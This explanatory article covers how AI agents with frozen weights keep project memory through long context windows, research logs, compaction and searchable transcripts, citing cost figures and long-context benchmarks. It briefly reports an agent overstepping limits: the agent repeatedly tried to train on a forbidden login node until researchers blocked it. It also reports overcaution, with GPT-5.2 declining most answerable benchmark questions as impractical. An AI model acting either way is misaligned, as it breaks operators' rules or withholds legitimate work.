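# Long context windows, research logs and retrieval as project memory for AI models with frozen weights

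## What a frozen model forgets during a research project

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text and then produces text. It learns before release, and its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned, normally stay fixed once people start using it. A model in this state is called frozen. Fixed weights cause no trouble with a question that takes a minute to answer, but a research project runs for weeks, and whoever carries it out should know more at the end than at the beginning. Because a frozen model cannot put new knowledge into its weights, the software around it has to store that knowledge as text, which serves as the project's memory, and supply it to the model again later.

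### Weights, tokens and sessions

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the network gives useful outputs. After training, telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

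Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can read at once. Everything has to fit inside it, including the user's question, the earlier replies, the files and the output of any program the model has run. Current flagship Claude models can take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

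Text in the context window can change what a model does without changing its weights. A model shown a few examples of an unfamiliar notation will usually continue in that notation, and a model shown a table in which a certain setting made a network worse will tend to propose a different setting. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it on a broad scale in 2020. Once the examples are gone from the window, the model behaves as it did before.

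By itself, a model only turns text into more text. To run experiments, it needs an agent harness, the software that gives it tools, files and repeated turns. The model and harness together make an agent. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a harness to have four things: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the outcome; an interface to tools; some control over what enters and leaves the context window; and limits and checks on what the agent does. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that the harness also determines where the agent's working state is stored.

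A session is one continuous run of an agent, from an empty context to its end or reset. Within a session, the model keeps track of earlier work by rereading it. At every turn, the harness sends the model the entire window, which contains the instructions, the conversation so far, and each command with its output. The harness then appends the model's next step and sends the longer text at the following turn. Nothing accumulates outside that text. The session ends when the window is full or the allotted computer time runs out, though some harnesses put this off through compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. The next session starts with a fresh text and the same weights the model had on the first day of the project. Anthropic's engineers wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

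A frozen model "forgets" between sessions only in the loose sense that its new context window lacks what the old one contained. Files on disk survive, so whatever an agent writes to a file in one session can go into the window of the next, but someone or something has to load it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model keeps an index of notes for itself, and the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that index, whichever limit comes first, at the start of each session. Notes beyond that point have no effect until the agent opens them. Even the notes that load are only more context, and according to Anthropic's documentation they guide the model without binding it.

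### Four kinds of project memory

A ten-week project at University College Dublin shows roughly how much a frozen model can forget. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, gave a single language model a network design problem (an unusual type of image classifier), time on a shared computing cluster, and the freedom to choose its own experiments. It ran about a hundred. Its only memory across sessions was a research log, a file with one entry per experiment. The researchers roughly estimated that the project used tens of millions of tokens. Much of that must be text the model read repeatedly, but the total is still far more than a single million-token window can hold.

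A research project accumulates facts about the code and equipment, results, the reasons for decisions, and skill gained through practice.

The most basic things a frozen model forgets are facts about the code and equipment. The Dublin cluster did not allow training on the login node, the shared machine through which users enter, and it limited each user's large training jobs to two GPUs, the processors used for training. Neither fact is in any textbook. The agent twice tried to train on the login node before the researchers blocked it with a script. It also sometimes mistook queued jobs for running ones and drew spurious conclusions about their results. Another thing the model forgets is the current state of the work, such as which jobs are still running and what comes next. Without notes, an agent can often recover such facts by looking around, but it has to do so again in every session.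 Asawa (2026), in the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, gave the example of an unfamiliar database. An agent must explore its tables, columns and local oddities before answering questions from it, and an agent that starts afresh on each question repeats the exploration every time.

Most results are failures. Depending on the phase, between 12 and 38 per cent of the Dublin agent's changes improved the network. In one early failure, adding multi-head attention, a standard technique that splits a network's attention step into several parallel parts, lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. In another, raising the learning rate (the size of the training steps) to 0.004 lowered accuracy by 0.55 points, after smaller increases had helped.

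These failures are easy to lose because the agent kept successful changes in the code and reversed unsuccessful ones. A new session that read the code without the log would not see that multi-head attention had been tried, and it would be an obvious thing to try because it is the usual choice elsewhere. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes the same problem at Anthropic, where an agent wrote cosmology software over several days. It recommends recording failed approaches and why they did not work, because otherwise later sessions "will re-attempt the same dead ends". In Dublin a repeat would typically have taken two and a half hours of training, and the longest single run took six days.

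The reasons for decisions matter most when conditions change. The Dublin agent began on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. There, switching off mixup, a method that trains the network on blends of two images, gained 0.68 points. When the project later moved to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and to a larger network, switching mixup on gained 0.77 points. Safdar and Saadeldin's explanation is that the extra, blended images matter when there are that many classes to tell apart. A later session can't infer this from a bare note of "mixup off", but a note that ties the setting to the small ten-class problem at least gives it a reason to test again. The agent carried over several such settings without comment and needed several experiments to correct them. Épi, a research agent for mathematics, avoids part of this problem by storing its reason for abandoning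 each line of attack (Huang, Xu and colleagues, *Épi*, 2026).

Practised skill is harder to define. One example is reading training curves, the plots of a network's error during training. On several occasions the Dublin agent got a final accuracy within the noise, but threw out the run after seeing from the curve that it was diverging. A person gets quicker and surer at this over ten weeks, but in week ten a frozen model still has only the skill its original training supplied, plus whatever help the notes can give.

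Some skill does turn into rules. Safdar and Saadeldin had to spell out habits that human researchers follow without thinking, such as not calling a job done before reading its results, and they built some of these into scripts. Other skill is closer to recognition, and it is much less clear how to write that down. Mishra-Sharma's agent spent hours chasing bugs that, by his account, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. (Confusingly, the builders of agents also use "skill" for a file of instructions that the model loads for a particular sort of task. Such a file is a written procedure. Practised skill is what a person has after following the procedure fifty times.)

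Designers of research agents seem to provide least for preserving skill. The project record in *MatHarness* (2026), a harness for computational materials science, includes the current plan; completed and proposed experiments; failed experiments with a diagnosis of each; accepted, tentative and rejected claims; open questions; and links between decisions and their evidence. These cover facts, results and reasons thoroughly, but none corresponds to practised skill.

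### What counts as continual learning

Frozen models are usually said to lack continual learning, a term researchers use in a narrow and a wide sense. The narrow sense is older. In 1989 researchers showed that training a network on new material could overwrite what it had learned before, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting. For a long time afterwards, continual learning meant updating the weights on one task after another without causing such forgetting. Transformer's article uses the term in this sense and describes learning as fundamentally what happens when a model updates its weights.

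The wide sense also counts changes to contexts and to stored memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how well agents build on earlier professional assignments, puts both senses into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for everything the harness keeps outside them, such as notes and stored procedures. The new experience is e, which might be a test result, an error message or a reviewer's comment. U is the procedure that turns the old state and the new experience into the next state, and n counts the updates. In a frozen model θ never changes, so the update yields (θₙ, sₙ₊₁) and whatever the system learns has to go into s.

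On the wide definition, continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, whether the improvement is stored in the weights or in outside memory. In-context learning that disappears with its session does not qualify unless the harness saves the text and a later session reads it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a changed memory is not in itself evidence of learning, because the change must also stay usable, improve later behaviour, and leave existing abilities largely intact. An agent that adds to its log every day but keeps making the same mistakes does not meet this standard.

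Whether a frozen model can learn during a project depends on the definition of learning. Huang and colleagues ran Épi for a few days with its weights fixed, and it set 120 records in mathematics, most of them tighter packings of geometric shapes. In the narrow sense, the agent learned nothing, however many notes it kept. In the wide sense, it learned if later sessions did better because of what earlier sessions had stored, and settling that takes an experiment. The records alone cannot show it, since a strong model might have reached some of them without any stored experience. Asawa proposes running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with that experience wiped before every task. The gain is the first score minus the second, so a system that was good to begin with can have a high score and no gain.

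The narrow definition is still useful because it identifies an ability that frozen models lack by construction, but it does not settle whether research needs that ability.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) allowed methods to change the weights, the prompt or an outside memory, and found that success depended on what was changing in the world. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one method that only rewrote the prompt raised performance on finance questions by almost 40 per cent, then lost nearly all of that gain when the sequence moved on to biology. Results were better in tasks where the agent's earlier actions shaped the next step. In those tasks, a playbook of written advice that the system revised as it went beat the unaided model at every task length, and so did training the weights. Success fell for both methods as the tasks grew longer. A research project looks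 more like these tasks than like the finance and biology questions, but an eight-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about the systems that laboratories would use for research in late 2026.

This matters to a dispute about automated AI research, in which AI systems would do much of the work of building better AI systems. One side holds that a model that cannot learn on the job cannot run a long research project, however well it does on short tasks, so frozen models will not speed up AI development to a dangerous degree. The other side holds that a frozen model with a large context window and good notes as outside memory can run a project of any length, so the speed-up does not depend on models that update their own weights.

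## Keeping the whole project in a long context window

The most direct way to give a frozen model a memory of its project is to keep everything in the context window, including every file it opened, every command it ran and every result. Unlike with a shorter record, nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter. The approach fails when the project outgrows the window, and it can fail much earlier because models use text less reliably as the context gets longer.

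### How a transformer reads its context

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Inside the network, each token is a long list of numbers. In every layer the network computes three shorter lists from it: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network multiplies that token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token, which yields one score for each. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and then adds up the values in those proportions. For token i, with d the length of a key and both sums running over all tokens up to i:

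wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Through this operation, called attention, the model's representation of a result near the end of the window can include information about a setting that the agent chose 800,000 tokens earlier. Each layer runs several such operations in parallel, in units called heads.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The server therefore computes them once and keeps them in fast memory. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and it grows by the same amount with every token:

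bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each. Many models have fewer key-value heads than query heads because several query heads share one key and value. An ordinary large open model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token then needs 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte, and a million tokens need about 330 GB. A single agent's million-token context would therefore take roughly four times the memory of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre GPU of 2023.

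Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, because each new token is compared with all the tokens before it. Developers reduce this computation in several ways. The open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use full attention in only one layer out of four and linear attention, which takes less computation, in the rest. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to tokens within a fixed distance before it.

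OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their main models, so the research group Epoch AI tried to infer them from response times. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens and measured the wait for the first token of the reply. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the wait curved upward with length, as it would with a lot of full attention. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, it stayed close to a straight line, although the measurements were noisy. The fitted curves put both models at about 23 seconds for a million tokens, so the difference hardly matters at today's lengths. At ten million tokens, which neither model accepts, the same curves give about 19 minutes for Sol and under four for Opus 5. Epoch AI treats this extrapolation as a stress test, not a forecast. It argues that keeping more of an agent's history in the window could become economical if costs stay linear, but that outside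 memory may be the better choice if they grow quadratically. Among OpenAI's later models, GPT-6 Astra still has a sizeable quadratic part, while GPT-6.1 Sol's is 59 per cent smaller than GPT-6 Sol's.

### Paying to read the same text again

Suppose an agent adds 5,000 tokens to its context window at each of 200 steps, ending with a million. The harness resends the whole context at every step, so the model receives 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second, and so on. The total is 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 100.5 million tokens.

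Prompt caching removes most of this work. The server keeps the key-value cache between steps, so each time it processes only the 5,000 new tokens and loads the rest. Over the whole run it processes a million tokens from scratch and reads 99.5 million from the cache.

Developers charge much less for tokens that come from the cache. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists $10 per million tokens for ordinary input, $12.50 for writing to a cache that lasts five minutes, and $1 for reading from it. At those prices, the 200-step run costs about $1,005 without caching and $112 with it, excluding the model's output. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, with cache reads at a quarter of the previous price and input prices unchanged. If the price of cache writes also stayed the same, the run now costs about $37. OpenAI has also lowered its price for cached input, from $1 per million tokens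 on GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its *Flagship models* price list.

A prompt cache matches only from the start of the text up to the first difference. If an agent corrects an old note near the top of its window, the server has to reprocess everything after the correction. Epoch AI relied on this in its timing runs, where it put a new 16-digit number near the start of each prompt to make the server process everything after it.

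Caches also expire. The Dublin agent typically waited two and a half hours for a training run, which is longer than either cache lifetime Anthropic sells for Fable 5 (five minutes and one hour). Reloading a full million-token window after such a wait costs $12.50, or $1,250 for a hundred waits. OpenAI sells a 12-hour cache for GPT-6.2 Astra that would last through the wait, at $20 per million tokens written. These costs aren't a serious obstacle for a laboratory that runs one agent and already pays for the GPUs, but they add up when thousands of agents run at once.

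### How much of a project fits

The Dublin project's total of tens of millions of tokens includes rereading, so it overstates what has to fit in a window, where only new text counts. The table below estimates the new text for a project of the same size, a hundred experiments. Several of the inputs are guesses, marked as assumed, and the conversion rates are Epoch AI's rules of thumb.

| Material | Working | Tokens |
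|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 100 experiments × 20 steps each (assumed) × 5,000 tokens per step (assumed) | 10 million |
| Written log | 100 entries × 500 words each (assumed) × 4/3 tokens per word | 67,000 |
| Project code | 10,000 lines (assumed) × 10 tokens per line | 100,000 |
| Background papers | 20 papers (assumed) × 10,000 tokens each | 200,000 |

The raw transcript would fill ten windows of a million tokens each. The other three items total about 367,000 tokens and fit easily in one. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the guesses. With only five steps per experiment, the transcript would still run to 2.5 million tokens, and with entries ten times as long, the log alone would still fit in one window.

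Another estimate gives a similar figure for the raw material. In an essay on long contexts, Epoch AI estimated that a person at work reads about 30,000 tokens of text a day and thinks about another 60,000, assuming thought runs at the speed of speech. It rounded the total to 100,000, which would come to about five million tokens over ten five-day weeks. Pictures use many more tokens than text. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens per screenshot, a million tokens cover about half an hour of computer use.

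A full context window can hold everything a project has written down, but only a few days of its full transcript. An agent that keeps its whole transcript from the first day would probably run out of room in the second week of a ten-week project. A written log leaves out details that the transcript keeps, such as the exact shape of a training curve that led the agent to drop a run.

### Window sizes and the case for longer ones

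As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a million-token window for each of its four current models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to the flagship Fable 5.2. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, because the model's reply has to fit in the same window. Prices for long prompts differ more than the length limits do. Claude models charge the same rate per token at any length, while GPT-6 Astra charges double the input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens, according to the same OpenAI page. In March 2026, Google had a similar threshold at 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to a price comparison by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models.

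Windows were already this large in May 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million tokens. In April 2025 Meta advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout. Using data on 123 models up to June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest windows had grown about thirtyfold per year since mid-2023, with a 90 per cent interval of ten to fifty. At that rate, the leading developers' windows would have passed 30 million tokens by mid-2026, but they stayed near one million, as Kai Williams had forecast with 80 per cent confidence in Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*.

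Epoch AI also tried to measure how much of the window models could use. It estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80 per cent, averaged over two tests. One test asks about long works of fiction. The other, MRCR, gives the model a long conversation in which a user has made several similar requests, such as for poems on the same subject, and asks it to reproduce the reply to one of them. Among the top models, this 80 per cent length rose more than 250-fold in nine months. The estimates ranged from 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a ten-million-token window, to about 877,000 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

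The Gemini figure is flattering, as Epoch AI made clear, because it comes from the easiest version of MRCR, which has a single distracting passage. With seven distractors, the same model stayed above 80 per cent only up to 8,000 tokens. The fiction test stopped at 192,000 tokens, so the figure for the best models is also partly extrapolated.

Epoch AI's essay concludes from the growth of context windows that a model with a long enough context could learn on the job without any change to its weights, because it could look back on its earlier mistakes and corrections and act on them. The essay suggests that about 40 million tokens of text might hold several months of work experience.

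The essay partly accepts the objection that practised skill is lost when it is turned into text, and it offers partial answers. A much larger window requires less summarising, so less is lost. A model could spend idle time reworking its recent experience into more useful notes. The essay also raises the possibility that developers could store experience as a learned key-value cache, which is denser than words.

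The essay acknowledges several obstacles. In Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, models sometimes lost large sums well before their windows were full. Users also find that a model can fixate on early mistakes in a long conversation, so starting a new chat works better. Google DeepMind held back a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost. The argument therefore depends on models that have windows of tens of millions of tokens and can use them, and no such model has appeared in the past eighteen months.

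### Why accuracy falls as the window fills

Context degradation is the loss of accuracy as the text in the window grows, even when plenty of room remains. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers, calls it context rot and describes it as common to all models, though milder in some. Accuracy declines gradually rather than dropping suddenly at a particular length.

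The guide proposes three causes. The first is attention: n tokens form on the order of n² pairs, and the model becomes less able to capture the relations between them as n grows. The formula above suggests one way this could happen. The weights always add up to one, so a relevant sentence has to share that total with everything else in the window, which may be a million tokens long.

The second is training data, in which short texts are much more common than long ones, so models get less training in connecting things that are far apart. The third is position. A transformer needs a signal for each token's position in the text, and a common way to lengthen the window is to compress the positions of a longer text into the range used in training, which makes the model less precise about where things are. All three explanations are plausible, but the guide reports no experiment that distinguishes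 between them, and the second effect would shrink as developers train on longer texts.

*Lost in the Middle* (2024) made the problem famous. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. The models, which dated from 2023, did best when it came first or last and noticeably worse when it was in the middle. Developers have since largely solved the simple version of the task, the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one planted fact in a long text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes even RULER, a harder successor that was for some time the standard long-context test, as largely saturated for leading models.

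### Tests that combine scattered facts

Besides looking up single facts, researchers need to answer questions that require going through most of a project's record and combining what is there. For example, they may need to know which changes have helped on small networks but not on large ones, or whether a certain kind of run has been failing more often since a change to the code.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this. Its synthetic half consists of long lists of short texts, each with a date and a user ID. Each text is easy to classify by itself, for example as positive or negative in tone. The questions are about the whole list, such as which label is most common, how one user's texts divide among the labels, or whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. There are 400 questions at each length, and a wrong number earns partial credit if it is close.

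Most models scored below 50 per cent at 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of a modern context window. On the synthetic lists, Gemini 3 Pro started well ahead of the others but fell to about the level of Claude Sonnet by 256,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues then wrote the correct label next to every text, so that the models only had to find the right lines and count them. Scores rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and counting the lines rather than in judging the individual texts.

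In many of the failures, the model gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of reasoning tokens on 45 per cent of the questions and returned nothing. GPT-5.2 declined most questions as impossible or impractical. It attempted 32 per cent of them and got about half of those right, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83 per cent and got 44.5 per cent of those right. GPT-5.2 therefore answered about 17 per cent of all the questions correctly, compared with about 37 per cent for GPT-5, even though GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR. A higher reasoning setting helped the small model GPT-5 nano on short lists but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

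An agent would probably write a short program to count the labels instead of reading them. That approach works much less well on prose, and the other half of Oolong uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons over many hours, with jokes, digressions and corrections. The right answers come from records that fans made by hand of every dice roll and spell. On a single episode of around 55,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored about 59 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 51. An agent's raw transcript, with its false starts and revised conclusions, is probably closer to these conversations than to a tidy list.

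*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) studies what makes long texts hard for models, using a puzzle that a computer program could solve instantly. The model receives about 26,000 random words (about 128,000 tokens) and must find the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order. A harder version adds eight decoys, each a run of five words in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. The scores below are the percentage of 100 puzzles that each model solved on its high reasoning setting.

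| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sorted run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Same, with decoys scattered through the text | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Same, with decoys grouped near the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23 | 12 | 2 |

Every row has the same amount of text, and the two middle rows have the same number of decoys. Those two rows differ only in how the decoys are arranged, yet Opus 4.6 scores 1 per cent on one and 98 per cent on the other. Jain and Velingker suspect a cluster of near misses stands out as a region worth checking closely. They also found that length in tokens was a poor guide to difficulty when word length changed. When they used shorter words, so that the same 128,000 tokens held 60,000 words instead of 26,000, GPT-5.4 fell from 92 per cent to 10, even with a much larger allowance for reasoning.

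These scores overstate the problem somewhat. The main runs allowed only 16,000 tokens of output, and running out was the most common cause of failure. GPT-5.4's score on the plain puzzle rose from 62 to 92 per cent when it could write 128,000 tokens. Scattered decoys also did less harm in real documents, where Opus 4.6 dropped from 61 to 49 per cent and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36. Still, a research history contains many near misses, because dozens of experiments differ in a single setting, and in a raw transcript they are scattered among logs and error messages. A log that groups related experiments would give the same model the much easier task in the third row.

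### How far newer models have closed the gap

Newer models have improved most at finding particular things. CodingFleet, a website for developers, compared models from the first half of 2026 using other people's figures. The models found a single planted fact in a million tokens between 78 and 99 per cent of the time. On MRCR with eight similar passages at the same length, GPT-5.5 scored 74 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76, but the next version of Claude Opus, 4.7, scored only 32.

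The gains were larger on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can combine facts. The model receives a long list of links in a network and has to trace outwards from a starting point, which takes several passes through the list. At a million tokens, CodingFleet reported 45 per cent for GPT-5.5 and about 40 for Opus 4.6. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card (the safety and performance document that comes with a model) of June 2026, reported 68.1 for Opus 4.8 and 79.4 for Mythos 5, the restricted-access sibling of Fable 5. The best score at that length therefore rose by about 34 points within months. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens, so it lost almost 12 points when the text grew from a quarter of the window to nearly all of it.

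Cheap models are much worse at using long contexts. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's budget model Luna scored 41.3 per cent on MRCR, against 91.5 for the larger Sol, although the two were close on most other tests. A laboratory running many agents in parallel would be tempted to use the budget model for most of them.

Models have the weakest record on counting and comparing across a whole text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on Oolong's synthetic lists began to fall at around 40,000 tokens. From that length on, a much smaller open model matched it by dividing the list among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and its successors may well stay accurate at greater lengths. Developers are also moving to other tests. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic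 lists only ProgramBench under long context, in place of retrieval or counting tests.

Developers' defaults also differ. Claude Code gives all Claude 5 models the full million tokens, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's programming agent Codex summarises its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, and senior OpenAI staff have advised users against raising that limit. Price may be part of the reason, since the surcharge starts at the same point, but OpenAI has also said it aims to keep needless text out of the window.

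The 40,000-token figure is the worrying one for a research project, because the log in the estimate above, with 500 words for each of a hundred experiments, is already longer than that. An agent with such a log in its window can almost certainly find out whether it has tried multi-head attention. It is much less certain that the agent can reliably work out what all of its failures have in common just by reading the log.

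## Summarising or looking up what no longer fits

The raw transcript of a hundred experiments is about ten times too long for a million-token window, so an agent has to remove some of the text to keep working. It can replace old text with a summary (compaction), or store the text outside the window and search it when a question comes up. Most agents now do both.

### How compaction works

The harness counts the tokens in the window and starts compaction before the limit, to leave the model room to write. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) describes the full procedure for a small research agent that answers questions from a collection of documents. The agent's window holds 32,768 tokens and the model can write up to 4,096 at a time, so compaction starts at 28,672.

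At that point the harness adds an instruction to the end of the window, telling the model that the window is about to be emptied and asking for a summary that, together with the original question, would be enough to continue from. The summary has to cover the main findings and the documents that support them, any candidate answers and how far the agent has checked them, the unproductive searches, and the next steps. The harness then empties the window and refills it with the standing instructions, the question, the summary and the number of turns left.

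Claude Code works in much the same way. According to Anthropic, the model's summary keeps design decisions, open bugs and implementation details, and drops repeated command output. The harness then adds the five files the agent opened most recently. For long, difficult runs, Anthropic advises developers to tune their compaction instruction until the summary contains everything relevant, and only then to make the summary shorter.

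Summarising can fail for mundane reasons. If several long documents arrive in a single turn, the text can overshoot the threshold so far that the request for a summary no longer fits, and the harness of Yang and colleagues then drops the oldest turns before the model has summarised them. In one of their set-ups, an untrained model answered about a third of the summary requests with a tool call, until the researchers switched the tools off for that step. The model also writes its summary when the window is fullest, which is when context degradation is worst.

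Losses also build up, because each new summary has to cover the previous summary as well as the new work. Codex compacts its context before it reaches 272,000 tokens, so a ten-million-token project would go through about 37 rounds. If each round had a 5 per cent chance of dropping any given detail, about 15 per cent of the details from the first day would survive to the end. The 5 per cent is invented, and a model will protect whatever looks important. But it can't protect a detail that looks unimportant at the time.

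### Clearing old outputs and using subagents

Most of a transcript is usually tool output, such as file listings, documents and the logs of training runs. Once the agent has acted on a listing, it seldom needs it again, so a harness can delete old outputs and keep the agent's reasoning and commands. Anthropic considers this one of the safest forms of compaction. Yang and colleagues tested a version that replaces each deleted output with a short placeholder giving its length. To avoid invalidating the prompt cache too often, their harness clears outputs in batches, down to half the threshold, and then leaves the text unchanged until the window fills again.

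A subagent keeps most of the text needed for a subtask out of the main agent's window from the start. The main agent hands the subtask, such as finding where a program sets its learning rate, to another run of a model with its own empty window. The subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a report of typically 1,000 to 2,000. That report is also a summary, and the subagent writing it has seen even less of the project than the main agent has.

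Developers can combine these methods. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation suggests using compaction to keep the context window manageable and having the agent save to files any information that must not be lost in the summary.

### Choosing what to keep in advance

An agent compacting its context must decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. Suppose a training run prints an odd warning, finishes normally and gives a reasonable score. A sensible summary would leave the warning out. Forty runs later, a pattern of strange results points to a faulty GPU, and the warning would have shown which earlier results to throw out. Anthropic warns more generally that aggressive summaries can drop subtle details that later turn out to be critical.

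One way to handle text that no longer fits is to store all of it and decide later what to load. *MemGPT* (2023) took this idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its much larger disk. The model itself moves text in and out of the context window, using tools to edit a notepad, file passages in an archive and search old messages.

GrepMem, which Yang and colleagues introduced in November 2026, is much simpler. It compacts as described above, but the harness also copies every message, command and output to a plain-text log that nobody edits. After the first compaction, the model gets one extra tool, which searches the log for a pattern and needs no index or second model. It is named after grep, a command that prints every line of a file matching a pattern. The pattern can be a single word or something looser, such as "born in" followed by any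 year of the twentieth century. The tool returns up to ten matches at a time, oldest first, each with a neighbouring line and a label for the turn it came from. It can also return only the number of matches.

The experiment compared five strategies on the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters:

- stopping when the window is full (a baseline called ReAct)
- clearing old tool outputs
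- summarising alone (a method called SUPO)
- a MemGPT-style memory
- GrepMem

Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model under each of the five strategies, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to correct answers. All five copies were trained with the same recipe on the same 4,000 tasks.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on several tests, before and after training. In BCP-Multi, the agent researches three hard questions in one session, with up to 60 turns and a collection of 100,000 documents. In ContextBench, the agent receives a long stream of records, from 33,000 to 968,000 tokens, and only afterwards gets 24 questions about it. Half of the benchmark requires giving exact stored values, and the other half requires finding or counting entries in a service log. In AMA-Bench, the agent answers questions about the recorded runs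 of other agents, including why something happened and how the state of things changed.

| Strategy | BCP-Multi | ContextBench, exact values | ContextBench, log entries | AMA-Bench, streamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when full | 0.0 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 26.2 → 26.6 |
| Clear old outputs | 18.6 → 34.8 | 13.3 → 20.7 | 5.5 → 6.6 | 42.1 → 44.9 |
| Summarise | 45.2 → 38.1 | 10.9 → 13.9 | 6.6 → 6.6 | 41.7 → 45.2 |
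| MemGPT-style | 34.4 → 39.9 | 95.8 → 99.9 | 48.9 → 50.0 | 46.1 → 45.4 |
| GrepMem | 40.9 → 46.9 | 93.9 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 95.3 | 45.8 → 46.1 |

On ContextBench, GrepMem reached 95 to 97 per cent after training, while the two strategies that discard text never exceeded 21 per cent. The test's design almost guarantees such a gap, because each stored value ends in an arbitrary code that the answer has to reproduce, and no summary can hold thousands of these codes. The more informative result is that a small model could write search patterns good enough to find the codes in a stream thirty times the size of its window, and could do most of this before any training. The results on the log questions are also encouraging, because those questions include the kind of counting that much larger models did badly at on Oolong when they counted by reading. A search tool gives an exact count when a pattern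 can describe the things to count.

GrepMem's 8.8-point lead over summarising on BCP-Multi is weaker evidence. Before training, plain summarising led by 4.3 points, and more than half of the swing came from the summarising agent getting worse during training. GrepMem leads by only 1.7 points when each method is judged by its better score, from before or after training. Scores also varied a good deal during training, and the summarising agent scored 42.9 at the evaluation just before the one the table reports.

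On AMA-Bench, GrepMem's lead over summarising after training was only 0.9 points, and it used 2.3 times as many tokens. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that many of the questions concern causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve. On other benchmarks, GrepMem used few extra tokens, only 6 per cent more than summarising on BCP-Multi and 19 per cent more on ContextBench, where the MemGPT-style agent used more than three times as many as GrepMem.

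These results come from one small model with a small window, and 15 per cent of the training tasks resembled ContextBench. Still, the pattern makes sense for a research project. A searchable transcript would let an agent recover the exact settings of an earlier run or find every run that printed a certain warning. It would help much less in working out why a family of experiments failed.

### Turning a codebase into vectors

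Pattern search only works if the agent can guess the words in the text. Codebase indexing tries to remove that requirement by searching for meaning. It has four steps:

1. A program splits every file into chunks, for example of 1,000 characters each.
2. An embedding model, a neural network trained for the purpose, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
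3. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector q, and the system scores each chunk vector c by the angle between the two: similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖).
4. The system ranks the chunks by this score and places the best few in the context window.

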